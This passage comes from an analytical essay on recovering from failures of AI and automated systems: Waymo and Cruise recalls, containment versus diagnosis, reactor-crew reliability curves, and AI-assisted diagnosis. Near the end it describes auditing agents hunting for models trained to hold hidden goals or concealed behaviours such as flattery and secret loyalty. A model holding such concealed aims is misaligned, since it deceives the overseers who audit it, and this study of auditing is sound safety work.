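The recall report describes limits on where and when Waymo's robotaxis could drive, and the company was still developing the change in how they respond to water. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* instead blames a software patch that didn't work. The limits failed because the signal came too late, and restrictions like these protect people only if someone can recognise dangerous conditions in advance.

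Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had been suspended since April. Suspending service keeps the cars out of floods, whatever is wrong with their software. The damage in Atlanta was small. AJC (2026) reports that one car needed recovery and a handful of others were held up. So the first containment measure didn't fully work, but Waymo had time to try a stronger one.

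### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

A second Waymo recall lets us compare containment and repair, because the company alternated between them. The table combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with press accounts of what happened in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, in six events | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it learns of and responds to closures |
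| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | On 19 May Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has found and dealt with the root causes |
| 16–29 June | | Waymo installs new software, and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Entered closed lanes in eight incidents | On 6 November Waymo makes an update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
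| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | California bars Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, and Waymo then halts freeway driving everywhere |

Waymo's engineers took less than a month after the May incidents to produce a partial explanation and new software. They concluded that the cars sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise a construction zone, or did both. The new software addressed each problem and also slowed a car that might already be in a construction zone.

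Yet the cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. The new recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This resembles the spring fault but may not be the same one, since the June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and the November recall also covers the sixth. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of cars at 4,488. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents and was still working on a remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

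Keeping the cars off freeways was more dependable than the repair. It required no explanation of why the cars misread cones, and while it was in force nobody had to predict which cones they would misread next. New incidents occurred within about a month of the partial measures in April and within three days of those on 6 November.

Waymo could not lift its May restriction on freeway service just because it had contained the failure. Its safety committee had explicitly tied the restriction to finding the root causes, and it lasted 37 days. The school bus fix of 2025 had a similar history, with more incidents following a plausible explanation. In both cases, the hard part was knowing when it was safe to end containment.

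### Nothing good to go back to

Rolling back works only if an earlier version didn't have the flaw. A new product has no earlier version, and an old flaw may be present in every version, as seems to have happened with Waymo's handling of floods. Rolling back also doesn't help when the model hasn't changed but conditions have, such as when the economy shifts and a bank's lending model starts to approve bad loans.

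Rolling back to even a good earlier version removes the source of the errors but doesn't correct those already made. At 50 payments a second, a fraud filter that wrongly blocks one payment in a thousand makes 4,320 errors a day, or about 130,000 in a month. Lenders and other models may still be relying on those errors after the rollback, just as the false claims in Yu and colleagues' experiment persisted after their promoters stopped.

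Cleaning up doesn't always require a diagnosis. If the firm kept its records, it can run the old filter on the month's payments and review the ones where the two filters disagree. Patterson and colleagues proposed a more general method of rewinding the system's data to a point before the fault, repairing the fault, then replaying what users did since. Both approaches need good logs, and neither can undo effects outside the computer, such as a flight a customer missed because of a blocked payment.

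Containment also has drawbacks when people depend on the service. Atlanta could do without Waymo for a few days because it has other taxis. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith called a pause right in the short term, but said that in the long run a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world keeps running in it. A hospital or a power grid may be able to do without its automated system for only hours, unless its staff can still run things by hand.

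Stopping can itself do harm. One stationary car is usually safe, but a hundred of them, or one in the wrong lane, can hold up an ambulance. The Next Web reports that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo cars stalled across the city and blocking intersections, and that more than a hundred of another company's driverless cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan in April 2026. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that during a storm in San Francisco in November 2026, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from the street and blocked one of the few lanes still open.

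### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Some failures continue after engineers have removed the trigger, because a feedback loop keeps the system in a bad state. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) called these metastable failures.

Suppose the payment service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. A faulty release slows it down, requests start to time out, and customers' apps automatically repeat each failed request once. The service now receives 1,600 requests a second. Engineers undo the release, which restores the capacity of 1,000, but the service is still overloaded. It spends its time on requests that customers' apps have already given up on, so nearly all of them fail and the apps keep repeating them. If $r$ is the number of new requests a second, the service recovers only when

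$$2r < 1{,}000$$

The engineers therefore have to turn away at least 300 of the 800 new requests every second until the backlog clears.

An engineer who relies on undoing the last change will be baffled by a metastable failure, because undoing the change that triggered it doesn't help. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) found 22 such failures in public reports from 11 organisations, including at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade. Automatic retries helped sustain more than half of the 22.

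To end a failure sustained by a retry loop, engineers need some understanding of the traffic between components, but not of how any one component works inside. They can read the retry rule, and they can often break the loop by cutting traffic sharply without identifying the trigger. A learned component in the loop makes this harder. Teams of AI agents may repeat failed requests in ways that nobody wrote down as a rule, so engineers would have to estimate the extra load by watching it.

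### A safe response to the wrong event

An automatic safety response has to fit what has happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then automatically pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

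Pulling over was the car's safe state. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact, according to an investigation that Cruise commissioned and the company's November 2023 recall filing. Clearing the lane is sensible after a minor side impact. If the software had correctly classified the crash as a frontal collision, the car would have stayed where it was.

Cruise's engineers could not have intervened in the few seconds this took, no matter how easy the software was to understand. The car had to decide automatically, and its decision rested on a wrong assessment of the situation. Such detection failures limit the protection that the Simplex architecture and ISO 26262 can provide, since both assume that the system can correctly determine when and how to react. The recall of 950 cars was meant to make them stay put after similar crashes, but California had already suspended Cruise's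 driverless permits on 24 October, and the company had stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. Regulators and managers could contain the failure by taking the whole fleet off the road, but only after the injury.

### When containment is enough

For a system to survive without a diagnosis, its operators must meet a shorter deadline than premise 1 implies:

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{localize}} + T_{\text{contain}} < W$$

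Operators can locate a failure in almost no time if they are willing to shut down a large part of the system at once, as ByteDance does with its groups of machines. The opacity of a learned component may still delay detection, but operators can skip the weeks or months of work on its mechanism.

Operators who contain a failure don't need to diagnose it if they can accept the contained system indefinitely. The payment firm might keep its old filter permanently, or train a new one that passes the same tests. It can also tolerate a recurring fault if each recurrence does little damage and is easy to spot. Meta's engineers could accept an interruption every three hours because they lost only a little work each time.

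In other cases, containment gives a firm more time. Suppose scams have changed and the old filter lets through £2,000 more in fraud each day than the new one did. If the firm can afford to lose £100,000, it has 50 days to find a better solution. An explanation that takes two weeks would arrive in time, even if the original window was only three days. One that takes four months would still be too late, and the firm would have to replace the filter without understanding it.

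California will not let Waymo's cars back on freeways until the company proves that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo might prove this by testing the cars, without explaining every past error, but the tests would cover only the cone layouts that somebody thought to include.

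## When does slow diagnosis close the recovery window?

To save a failing system, people have to contain the failure or repair the component within the recovery window $W$. Containment takes detection, localization and action. Repair takes detection, diagnosis, a fix and a test of the fix. If containment can work for a share $c$ of failures, the chance of recovery is

$$P(\text{recovery}) = c\,P(T_{\text{contain}} < W) + (1-c)\,P(T_{\text{repair}} < W)$$

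Slow diagnosis does no harm if $c$ is 1, because diagnosis time drops out of the calculation. If $c$ is 0, premise 1 is always true and the outcome depends entirely on how quickly engineers can explain the fault.

The formula leaves out the time lost to failed containment attempts. Engineers don't know in advance whether containment will work, so they usually try a rollback first, and if it fails, they have less time left for repair. A failure that people contain too late might still have been repaired in time. The formula also treats containment as permanent, but Waymo's flood restrictions held for only 30 days.

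### Why averages mislead

Suppose the recovery window is 24 hours and two components each take 12 hours to repair on average. The first always takes 12 hours. The second takes 2 hours nine times out of ten and 102 hours one time in ten. Engineers always save the system when the first component fails, but lose it in a tenth of the second component's failures.

When the typical repair is too slow, variation in repair time helps instead. If every repair took exactly 40 hours, engineers would always miss a 24-hour deadline, but if repair times vary around 40 hours, a few repairs finish in time.

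A lognormal distribution is a convenient way to describe such times. It never goes below zero, and it has a long tail of slow cases. If $m$ is the median repair time and $\sigma$ measures the spread, then

$$P(T_{\text{repair}} < W) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(W/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With $\sigma = 1$, one repair in 20 takes more than five times the median, and the mean is 1.65 times the median.

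### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An ordinary component has a median repair time of 2 hours. A learned component takes either 1.7 times as long, roughly the ratio measured at Microsoft, or 20 times as long, and $\sigma$ is 1 throughout. With no containment, the chances of recovery are:

| Recovery window | Ordinary component | Learned, 1.7 times as long | Learned, 20 times as long |
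|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.6% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 24 hours | 99% | 97% | 30% |
| 3 days | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 72% |
| 30 days | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99.8% |

When the recovery window is ten minutes, people lose nearly every system, whatever it is made of, and when it is 30 days, they save nearly all of them. Opacity changes the outcome only for windows between those lengths, and the size of the change depends on how much opacity slows diagnosis.

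A little algebra shows the worst case. If the learned component takes $k$ times as long, the gap between the two chances of recovery is widest when $W = m\sqrt{k}$, and its size there is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln k}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

For $k = 1.7$, the gap peaks at 21 percentage points with a window of about 2 hours 36 minutes, and it exceeds ten points for windows between about 45 minutes and nine hours. For $k = 20$, it peaks at 87 points with a window of about nine hours, and it exceeds ten points for windows between about half an hour and six days.

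But a small factor can matter more than it appears to in percentage points. With a 24-hour window, a factor of 1.7 raises the share of systems lost from 0.65 to 2.5 per cent, nearly four times as many. A payment firm might not notice the difference, but a chemical plant operator should care about it.

Now add containment. Suppose it can work for 80 per cent of failures and takes a median of one hour, again with $\sigma = 1$. Then engineers who have 24 hours contain 99.9 per cent of the failures that they can contain at all. With the factor of 20, the chance of recovery is

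$$0.8 \times 0.999 + 0.2 \times 0.305 \approx 0.86$$

So recovery climbs from 30 per cent to 86 per cent although nobody has become any quicker at explaining neural networks. If containment works equally often and equally fast for both kinds of component, the loss due to slow diagnosis is simply

$$(1-c)\,\big[P(T_{\text{ordinary}} < W) - P(T_{\text{learned}} < W)\big]$$

where both times are repair times. The argument therefore needs a window in the middle range, a large factor, and containment that often fails. If any of these is missing, the product is close to zero.

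An 86 per cent chance of saving the system is still poor by engineering standards. With the same containment, people would lose the system in about one in seven failures of the learned component, compared with about one in 500 failures of the ordinary component. To raise the learned component's figure to 95 per cent, they would need containment to work in 93 per cent of failures.

They could also try to speed up diagnosis. Halving the median repair time, from 40 hours to 20, raises recovery from 86 to 91 per cent. Making containment possible for 90 per cent of failures instead of 80 raises it to 93 per cent. A firm can often do this by keeping an old version of the filter ready and a few clerks trained. Without any containment, halving the repair time would raise recovery far more, from 30 to 57 per cent.

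The table shows few systems saved within a ten-minute window because its figures are for containment by people. Even if 80 per cent of failures can be contained, a median containment time of one hour saves only about 3 per cent of systems. Software that contained the failure in a median of one minute would save about 79 per cent. This is why car makers measure the response times of their safety mechanisms in milliseconds and leave a mechanic to find the cause later.

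### How far the example depends on its assumptions

Learned faults may vary more than ordinary ones in how long they take to diagnose. Anthropic's engineers found the harmful word limit in four days, but researchers were still revising the explanation of emergent misalignment after more than a year. If $\sigma$ is 2 for the learned component, its chance of repair within 24 hours rises from 30 to 40 per cent. Setting $\sigma$ to 2 for the ordinary component would lower its chance from 99 to 89 per cent.

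A lognormal curve also leaves out faults that engineers never explain, such as the loss spikes in the training of Google's PaLM. If one fault in ten stays unexplained, repair can save at most 90 per cent of systems, however long the recovery window is.

The window is usually uncertain too, as PocketOS learned when Railway recovered data that Railway's documentation described as permanently lost. If $W$ is also lognormal, with a median of 24 hours and a $\sigma$ of 1, the chance of repair is 96 per cent for the ordinary component and 36 per cent for the learned one. This uncertainty makes the edges of the middle range less sharp but does not eliminate the range.

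Diagnosis time matters most, and nobody has measured it for faults in what a network has learned. If the median were four months, as a literal reading of the emergent misalignment case would suggest, only 8 per cent of systems without containment would be saved, even with a 30-day recovery window.

The value of $c$ is also hard to estimate, and using a single value for all learned components would hide differences between them. Microsoft's engineers ended most of the severe incidents in their AI services without changing any code, which suggests that containment often works there, but they traced none of those incidents to what a network had learned. At Waymo, new incidents occurred soon after the partial restrictions on freeways.

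### What reactor crews' times add

Nuclear engineers have spent decades trying to estimate a curve like $P(T < W)$. Their best-known attempt is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. THERP includes a time-reliability curve, which gives the probability that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event after a given number of minutes. The analyst reads off the probability for the time available, then adjusts it for plant conditions such as stress and training.

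THERP's curve came mainly from expert opinion, which the handbook itself calls speculative. Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, replaced it with measured times. They ran simulated accidents with 12 crews from the LaSalle nuclear plant and sorted the crews' responses into ten groups of similar actions. For starting a system that should have started by itself, the fitted curve gives these chances:

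| Minutes since the cue | Chance that the crew has not yet diagnosed the problem | 95% confidence limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 59–90% |
| 5 | 23% | 11–43% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 2.5–25% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.3–14% |
| 55 | 0.14% | 0.004–4.7% |

The last row comes from their worked case, in which a valve in an emergency cooling system has failed to open and the core will suffer damage after 70 minutes unless someone opens it by hand. A worker needs up to 15 minutes to reach the valve and open it, which leaves 55 minutes for diagnosis. The chance of failing to diagnose the problem in that time is 0.0014, and the chance of then failing to carry out the action is 0.000009, so failed diagnosis accounts for almost all the risk. The confidence limits are very wide because the group has only 18 observations, far too few to estimate the chance of a one-in-a-thousand event precisely.

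Weston and colleagues found that lognormal curves fitted their data well. Converted to natural logarithms, the spread $\sigma$ was between 0.7 and 1.2 for seven of the ten groups. These values support using 1 in the worked example, but only as a guess, because reactor crews in a simulator do very different work from engineers studying a neural network.

Nuclear analysts also use the word "diagnosis" differently. For them, it ends when the crew has recognised that something is wrong and chosen the right action. The crew can order someone to open a stuck valve without knowing why it stuck. In the terms used for learned components, the curve describes detection and enough localization to act, so it belongs in the containment half of the recovery formula. Nuclear analysts mostly ignore the other half. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US nuclear regulator (Kelly and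 Boring, 2009), lists good practices for counting recovery actions, and one is to exclude repair.

Crews took a median of 2.3 minutes to start a system that had failed to start, but 10.5 minutes, more than four times as long, to override a false control signal when nothing directly indicated that it was false. An opaque component such as a fraud filter presents much the same problem when its score is plausible but wrong.

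Another result suggests that expert judgment is a poor way to estimate the factor. Before they timed the crews by type of action, Weston and colleagues had asked operators and instructors to rate how hard each drill was, hoping to predict diagnosis times from the ratings. But ratings of how hard it was to choose the right action had no relationship to how long crews took to choose it. Raters disagreed so much that their scores for a single drill often covered nearly the whole scale, even though they rated it straight afterward. If experienced operators can't judge this for their own plant, we should put little trust in engineers' guesses about how long a network's next fault will take to explain.

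### When the crew has no procedure

Time-reliability curves assume that the crew has training and procedures for roughly the event it faces. An Idaho National Laboratory course describes THERP as a scenario-matching method, in which the analyst finds an already quantified case that resembles the new one. The course treats novel situations separately, because people must then solve the problem from scratch instead of following a rule.

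Kelly and Boring teach another method, SPAR-H, that allows for this with multipliers. It starts from a 1 per cent chance of failing to diagnose an event. The analyst multiplies by 5 if the problem is highly complex, by 50 if there is no procedure, and by 10 if the crew has little experience or training. These give a combined multiplier $M$ of 2,500. With three or more such handicaps the plain product could exceed 1, so SPAR-H uses

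$$P(\text{failure}) = \frac{0.01\,M}{0.01\,(M-1) + 1}$$

which gives 96 per cent. If the crew has more than twice the usual time, and more than half an hour, the analyst multiplies $M$ by 0.01, and the chance of failure drops to 20 per cent.

A team facing a new kind of fault in a network could plausibly have all three handicaps. But nobody calibrated the multipliers on such teams, and the "usual time" for a reactor alarm is minutes. The calculation is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size. It suggests that extra time helps a great deal in an unfamiliar situation, and that a written rollback procedure would greatly improve the same team's chances.

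### Detection before a forbidden state

Control engineers ask the stricter question of whether people or software can always detect a fault in time. They describe a machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them. Sensors and command logs record some events, but others, including faults, leave no direct record. In 1995, Sampath and colleagues defined a system as diagnosable if an observer can always become certain that a fault has happened within some fixed number of events after it occurs.

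Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune (2008), in *A fault tolerant architecture for supervisory control of discrete event systems*, give the definition formally. Let $L$ be all the sequences of events that the system can produce, $f$ the fault, $s$ any sequence that ends with $f$, and $t$ any continuation of it. The system is diagnosable if there is a number $n$ such that

$$\text{length}(t) \ge n \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every sequence in } L \text{ that looks the same as } st \text{ contains } f$$

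Two sequences look the same to an observer if they leave the same record. The observer is certain that a fault has occurred once no fault-free sequence could have left the observed record.

Detecting every fault eventually does not guarantee time to recover. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) include a small system that always shows its error in the end, but may behave normally for any number of steps first. An observer would detect every fault, but detection could take arbitrarily long. Even if detection had a time limit, the harm could come sooner.

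Andrea Paoli and Stéphane Lafortune therefore added a condition in *Safe diagnosability for fault-tolerant supervision of discrete-event systems* (2005). A system is safely diagnosable if it is diagnosable and the observer always becomes certain before the system carries out any forbidden sequence of events. This requires $T_{\text{detect}} < W$ in every case, with both measured in events instead of hours.

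Paoli and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has a tank, a pump, a pressure sensor, a main valve, a spare valve and a safety valve. Normally a controller opens the main valve, starts the pump, stops the pump and closes the valve. The main valve can stick shut, and nothing records when this happens. Running the pump against closed valves is forbidden.

1. The controller sends the command to open the main valve.
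2. If the valve works, the sensor shows no excess pressure. If it is stuck, the pressure stays high.
3. High pressure after an "open" command can only mean a stuck valve, so the observer is now certain.
4. The pump has not started yet, so the controller blocks the start command and uses the spare valve instead.

If the sensor only gave readings while the pump was running, the observer would still detect the fault, but only after the forbidden event, so the system would be diagnosable but not safely diagnosable. Without any sensor, the recorded commands would be the same whether or not the valve was stuck, so the system would not be diagnosable at all.

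Step 4 depends on a further property, which Paoli and colleagues call safe controllability. Once the observer is certain of the fault, the controller must still be able to block some event that comes before the harm. Together, the two properties guarantee containment, because the controller detects the fault while it can still act.

As with the reactor crews, the vocabulary is misleading. In this theory, a system is "diagnosable" if people can detect a fault. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) calls a system "isolatable" if they can also tell which type of fault occurred. A system can meet either definition without anyone knowing why the valve stuck. So a system can meet even this demanding safety standard without diagnosis in the sense of premise 1, as long as its designers did their work beforehand.

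### What learned components leave out

Designers need a model of the machine, a list of its likely faults, and a description of how it behaves after each one. Paoli and colleagues add the faults and the resulting behavior to the model before they build the controller. They assume that a fault is permanent and moves the system into a separate set of states. They also need a finite list of forbidden sequences.

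An engineer can list nearly all the ways a valve fails by writing "stuck open" and "stuck closed". Before April 2026, nobody could have included "writes worse programs when told to keep its text short" in such a list for Claude. A neural network also often has no moment of failure. A fraud filter may have had its flaw since training, and the settings that make it block an honest customer also make it catch thieves, so its faulty behaviour isn't a separate set of states.

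Even with time to act, a firm may be unable to confirm that there is a fault. Suppose the payment firm holds all approved payments until the evening, when it can still cancel them. It can then act before the forbidden event, which is money reaching a thief. But good filters make some mistakes too, so a good filter could also have produced the faulty filter's list of approvals for the day. Since no record can prove a fault, the filter isn't diagnosable in the strict sense, and therefore isn't safely diagnosable either.

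Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) allows the same event to produce different readings. *Safe Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (Liu and Qiu, 2008) extends the idea to systems whose events have given probabilities, which suits a filter better. *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* allows several observers, who could be a firm, its bank and its customers, and requires only that at least one of them detect the fault in time. All three approaches still need a model of what the faulty system does.

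Without such a model, the firm can count mistakes. Suppose the filter normally blocks one honest customer in 1,000 payments, and an update doubles the rate. In 9,000 payments the firm would expect nine wrongful blocks, give or take three, and it now sees about 18. That is three standard deviations too many, which is reasonable grounds for a rollback. More generally, if the normal rate is $p$ and the fault adds $\delta$, the firm needs about

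$$n \approx \frac{9p}{\delta^2}$$

payments to notice, provided it soon learns which blocks were wrong. A subtle fault takes much longer to detect, because halving $\delta$ quadruples $n$.

A service with 50 payments a second handles 9,000 of them in three minutes, while a shop with 500 a day needs 18 days. By then each has wrongly blocked about nine extra customers. If nobody can roll back the update, engineers have to repair the filter, and diagnosing the fault takes them just as long in either case. At the median diagnosis time of 40 hours, the shop would wrongly block about one more customer while they worked, and the busy service would block 7,200 more.

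## Can AI shorten the diagnosis of AI failures?

The figure of 40 hours in that example is based on people doing the diagnosing. A language model can read a thousand pages of logs in minutes, and a firm can run a hundred copies of it at once. If such models could explain a learned component's failures as quickly as engineers explain a bug in ordinary code, premise 2 would be false and the argument would fail.

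Language models can already label a small attribution graph for a few cents. Researchers have also tested them on larger jobs: tracing a mistake through a team of AI agents, finding the source of a cloud outage, and auditing a model for planted flaws.

### Finding the agent and the step

When a team of language-model agents gets something wrong, its log may hold dozens of messages, and the mistake may be far from the end. In automated failure attribution, a program reads the log and names the agent responsible and the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues published the first dataset for this task, Who&When, in May 2025. In it, the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run:

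$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ makes the run succeed}\,\}$$

In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), agents had to find the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error went into the final answer. The misreading is the decisive step, and any later steps only passed the error on.

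A developer often needs several minutes to tens of minutes to diagnose one failed run, according to *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026). That is fast enough for a single failure but too slow for thousands.

Early results were poor. Chen, Wang and colleagues report in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the agent responsible for the failure in 51 to 54 per cent of the Who&When runs, and the decisive step in only about 13 per cent. They thought this was partly because the Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not the input it received. They found that in at least 21 per cent of the cases, even developers could not reliably identify the decisive step from such a log.

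They therefore collected 220 failed runs with full records, including each agent's input, its instructions and the design of the system. GPT-4o found the right step in 17 per cent of these runs when given only the agents' outputs, and in 30 per cent when given the full records. In a further test, the program re-ran the system from a suspected step, steered the agent away from the suspected error, and watched the next three steps. This raised the figure to 33 per cent. Operators can get the larger of these two gains by keeping better logs, without any advance in AI.

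Later methods do better, at least on familiar material. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network, ASCon, on 3,208 labelled runs. It did well on other runs from the same collection but much worse on Who&When. In *BLADE*, a model checks whether each agent faithfully used the messages it relied on from other agents, then judges the whole log. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that filtering out irrelevant steps beforehand raised step accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, to 50.0 per cent. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5, what caused the failure.

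| Method | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2025 | Who&When | 51–54% | 12.5–13.5% |
| GPT-4o with full records (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) | Their own 220 runs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| ASCon (Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) | Same collection as its training | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| ASCon, no further training | Who&When | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given ASCon's suggestions | Who&When | 67.4% | 43.5% |
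| Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) | Who&When, teams designed by people | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| BLADE (Guo and colleagues, October 2026) | Who&When, teams designed by people | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| BLADE | Who&When, teams assembled by software | 66.7% | 54.0% |

On failures that arose naturally, the best methods of late 2026 find the exact step between a third and a half of the time. The figures for Opus 5 are rough because the test set probably has only 28 runs, so each run moves a score by 3.6 points. We can infer this size because all the scores on that part of the data are multiples of 1/28. A perfect score may also be impossible. When three experts first labelled the 220 runs independently, their agreement on the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

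Models could probably diagnose failures more accurately than they do in their answers. When Zheng and colleagues asked Qwen 7B, a small open model, to name the step, it was right at most 14.3 per cent of the time on the software-assembled teams. A simple classifier that read Qwen's activations found the step in 47.6 per cent of the same runs, close to the 50.8 per cent Opus 5 achieved by answering. Qwen had computed much of the information it needed but didn't use it in its answers.

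Cost is no obstacle. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE processed all 1,228 of their runs for about $1.90, or 0.15 cents each.

But even a perfect method of this kind would only locate the failure. An engineer would learn which agent misread which result, but not why the network misread it or what it will misread next. Attribution therefore helps mainly with containment, because the engineer can replace the faulty agent or have someone check its work.

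### Finding the source of a cloud incident

OpenRCA is a benchmark for root-cause analysis, in which a model searches tens of gigabytes of logs, measurements and request records for the cause of a failure. When OpenRCA appeared, an agent built for the task and running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 solved 11.34 per cent of cases. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 44.9 per cent in Codex, OpenAI's general programming agent. The same model solved only 31.8 per cent in the agent built for the task.

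Huang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the agents' unfamiliarity with the system. In one case, an agent (Codex or a similar one) blamed a network error counter because it had jumped the most. That counter is always noisy under load, and the real cause was an overloaded processor elsewhere, whose reading had changed less. The researchers then let agents keep notes from earlier diagnoses, both right and wrong, and adopt a new rule only after it passed tests. Across four models, average accuracy rose from 36.1 to 59.0 per cent at a similar running cost.

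Scores on other benchmarks vary widely. The best models in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) diagnosed 78 per cent of cases fully correctly on one test application and 68 per cent on another. In *ITBench-AA*, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis developed with IBM, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 47 per cent. But GPT-6 Astra solved all 108 trials in Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*, and a version of Google's Gemini 4 has since matched it. Edge Delta sells monitoring software and wrote the test itself. The test may be easier than the others, though it includes code that looks like the cause but isn't, and records that omit 99 per cent of requests. GPT-6 Astra is also newer than the models in the other studies, so scores near 50 per cent probably understate what AI can now do.

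It is less clear how many hours this saves. Huang and colleagues cite a Microsoft finding that attaching the right troubleshooting guide to a serious incident cut the average time to mitigate from about 18 hours to 13. An AI that could pick the right guide instantly might save those five hours, but not the other 13.

These benchmarks also mainly cover ordinary faults, such as an overloaded processor. A model that solves all of them speeds up diagnosis for the ordinary components that premise 2 compares with neural networks.

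### A bug that Opus 4.7 found

The clearest case of AI diagnosing a fault in an AI product also involves ordinary code. In an April 2026 test by Anthropic, Opus 4.7, given the other code repositories it needed for context, found the bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning. Opus 4.6 had missed it. Anthropic is now giving the AI reviewer access to more repositories. Like the finding about full records, this suggests that better access to information may help as much as a better model.

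The test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about. It doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 wrongly flags sound changes, and many false alarms would make it much less useful as a reviewer.

If AI speeds up the diagnosis of ordinary code more than that of learned components, the gap between them widens even as both improve. In the earlier worked example, an ordinary repair took a median of 2 hours and a learned one 40. Suppose AI cuts these to 12 minutes and 20 hours. The learned component now takes 100 times as long instead of 20. Without containment, the chances of recovery change as follows:

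| Recovery window | Ordinary, before and after | Learned, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% → 99% | 0.1% → 1% | 50 → 98 points |
| 24 hours | 99% → almost 100% | 30% → 57% | 69 → 43 points |

Nobody would be worse off than today. But in systems with a two-hour window, opacity would almost entirely determine whether people could diagnose a failure in time, whereas today they also fail to diagnose half of the ordinary failures in time. The argument would then apply to faster systems than it does today.

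### AI agents that audit models

Auditing is closer to the kind of diagnosis in premise 2, because an auditor looks for a tendency in the network itself. In July 2025 Anthropic tested three auditing agents built on Claude. One used conversation and interpretability tools to investigate a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The agent identified the goal in 13 per cent of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

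Running many investigations is easy, but recognising which one is right is harder. If each had an independent 13 per cent chance of being right, at least one of ten would be right 75 per cent of the time, but a person or program would still have to pick it out from the wrong ones.

Anthropic's second agent wrote tests for a suspected behaviour, and 88 per cent of them could distinguish a model with the behaviour from a normal one. The third held many varied conversations with a model and found seven of ten planted behaviours. The second agent turns a vague complaint about a model into something measurable, so an operator could use it to check a repair.

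AuditBench, a benchmark from 2026, made such comparisons more systematic. It has 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, all trained not to disclose them. An auditing agent looked for the behaviour with different sets of tools. Some tools that uncovered good evidence on their own did not help the agent, perhaps because it has to choose when to use a tool and interpret the output. The agent did best with tools that had other models write varied prompts for the suspect model. Tools for looking inside the network sometimes helped, but less.

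The quickest way to find a bad tendency in a model may be to provoke it with test inputs. The result can count as a diagnosis if it shows when the model will fail again, even if nobody has traced the mechanism. For example, an engineer could send a fraud filter thousands of invented transactions and find that it blocks customers who have recently moved house. The engineer could then predict further failures without an attribution graph.

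### Fast answers that are wrong

A wrong diagnosis can use up the time needed for a right one. Huang and colleagues describe a case, involving no AI, in which an engineer at a cloud company saw database connections drop sharply and blamed the database. Thirty minutes later, a colleague reported that fixing it hadn't helped. The true cause was an overloaded processor, and a restart ended the incident. A system that had to be repaired within 30 minutes would have been lost.

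AI agents could make such mistakes more often simply by proposing more causes. How much this matters depends on how long it takes to test a proposal. If each guess has an independent chance $q$ of being right and takes time $v$ to test, the chance of finding the cause within the window is about

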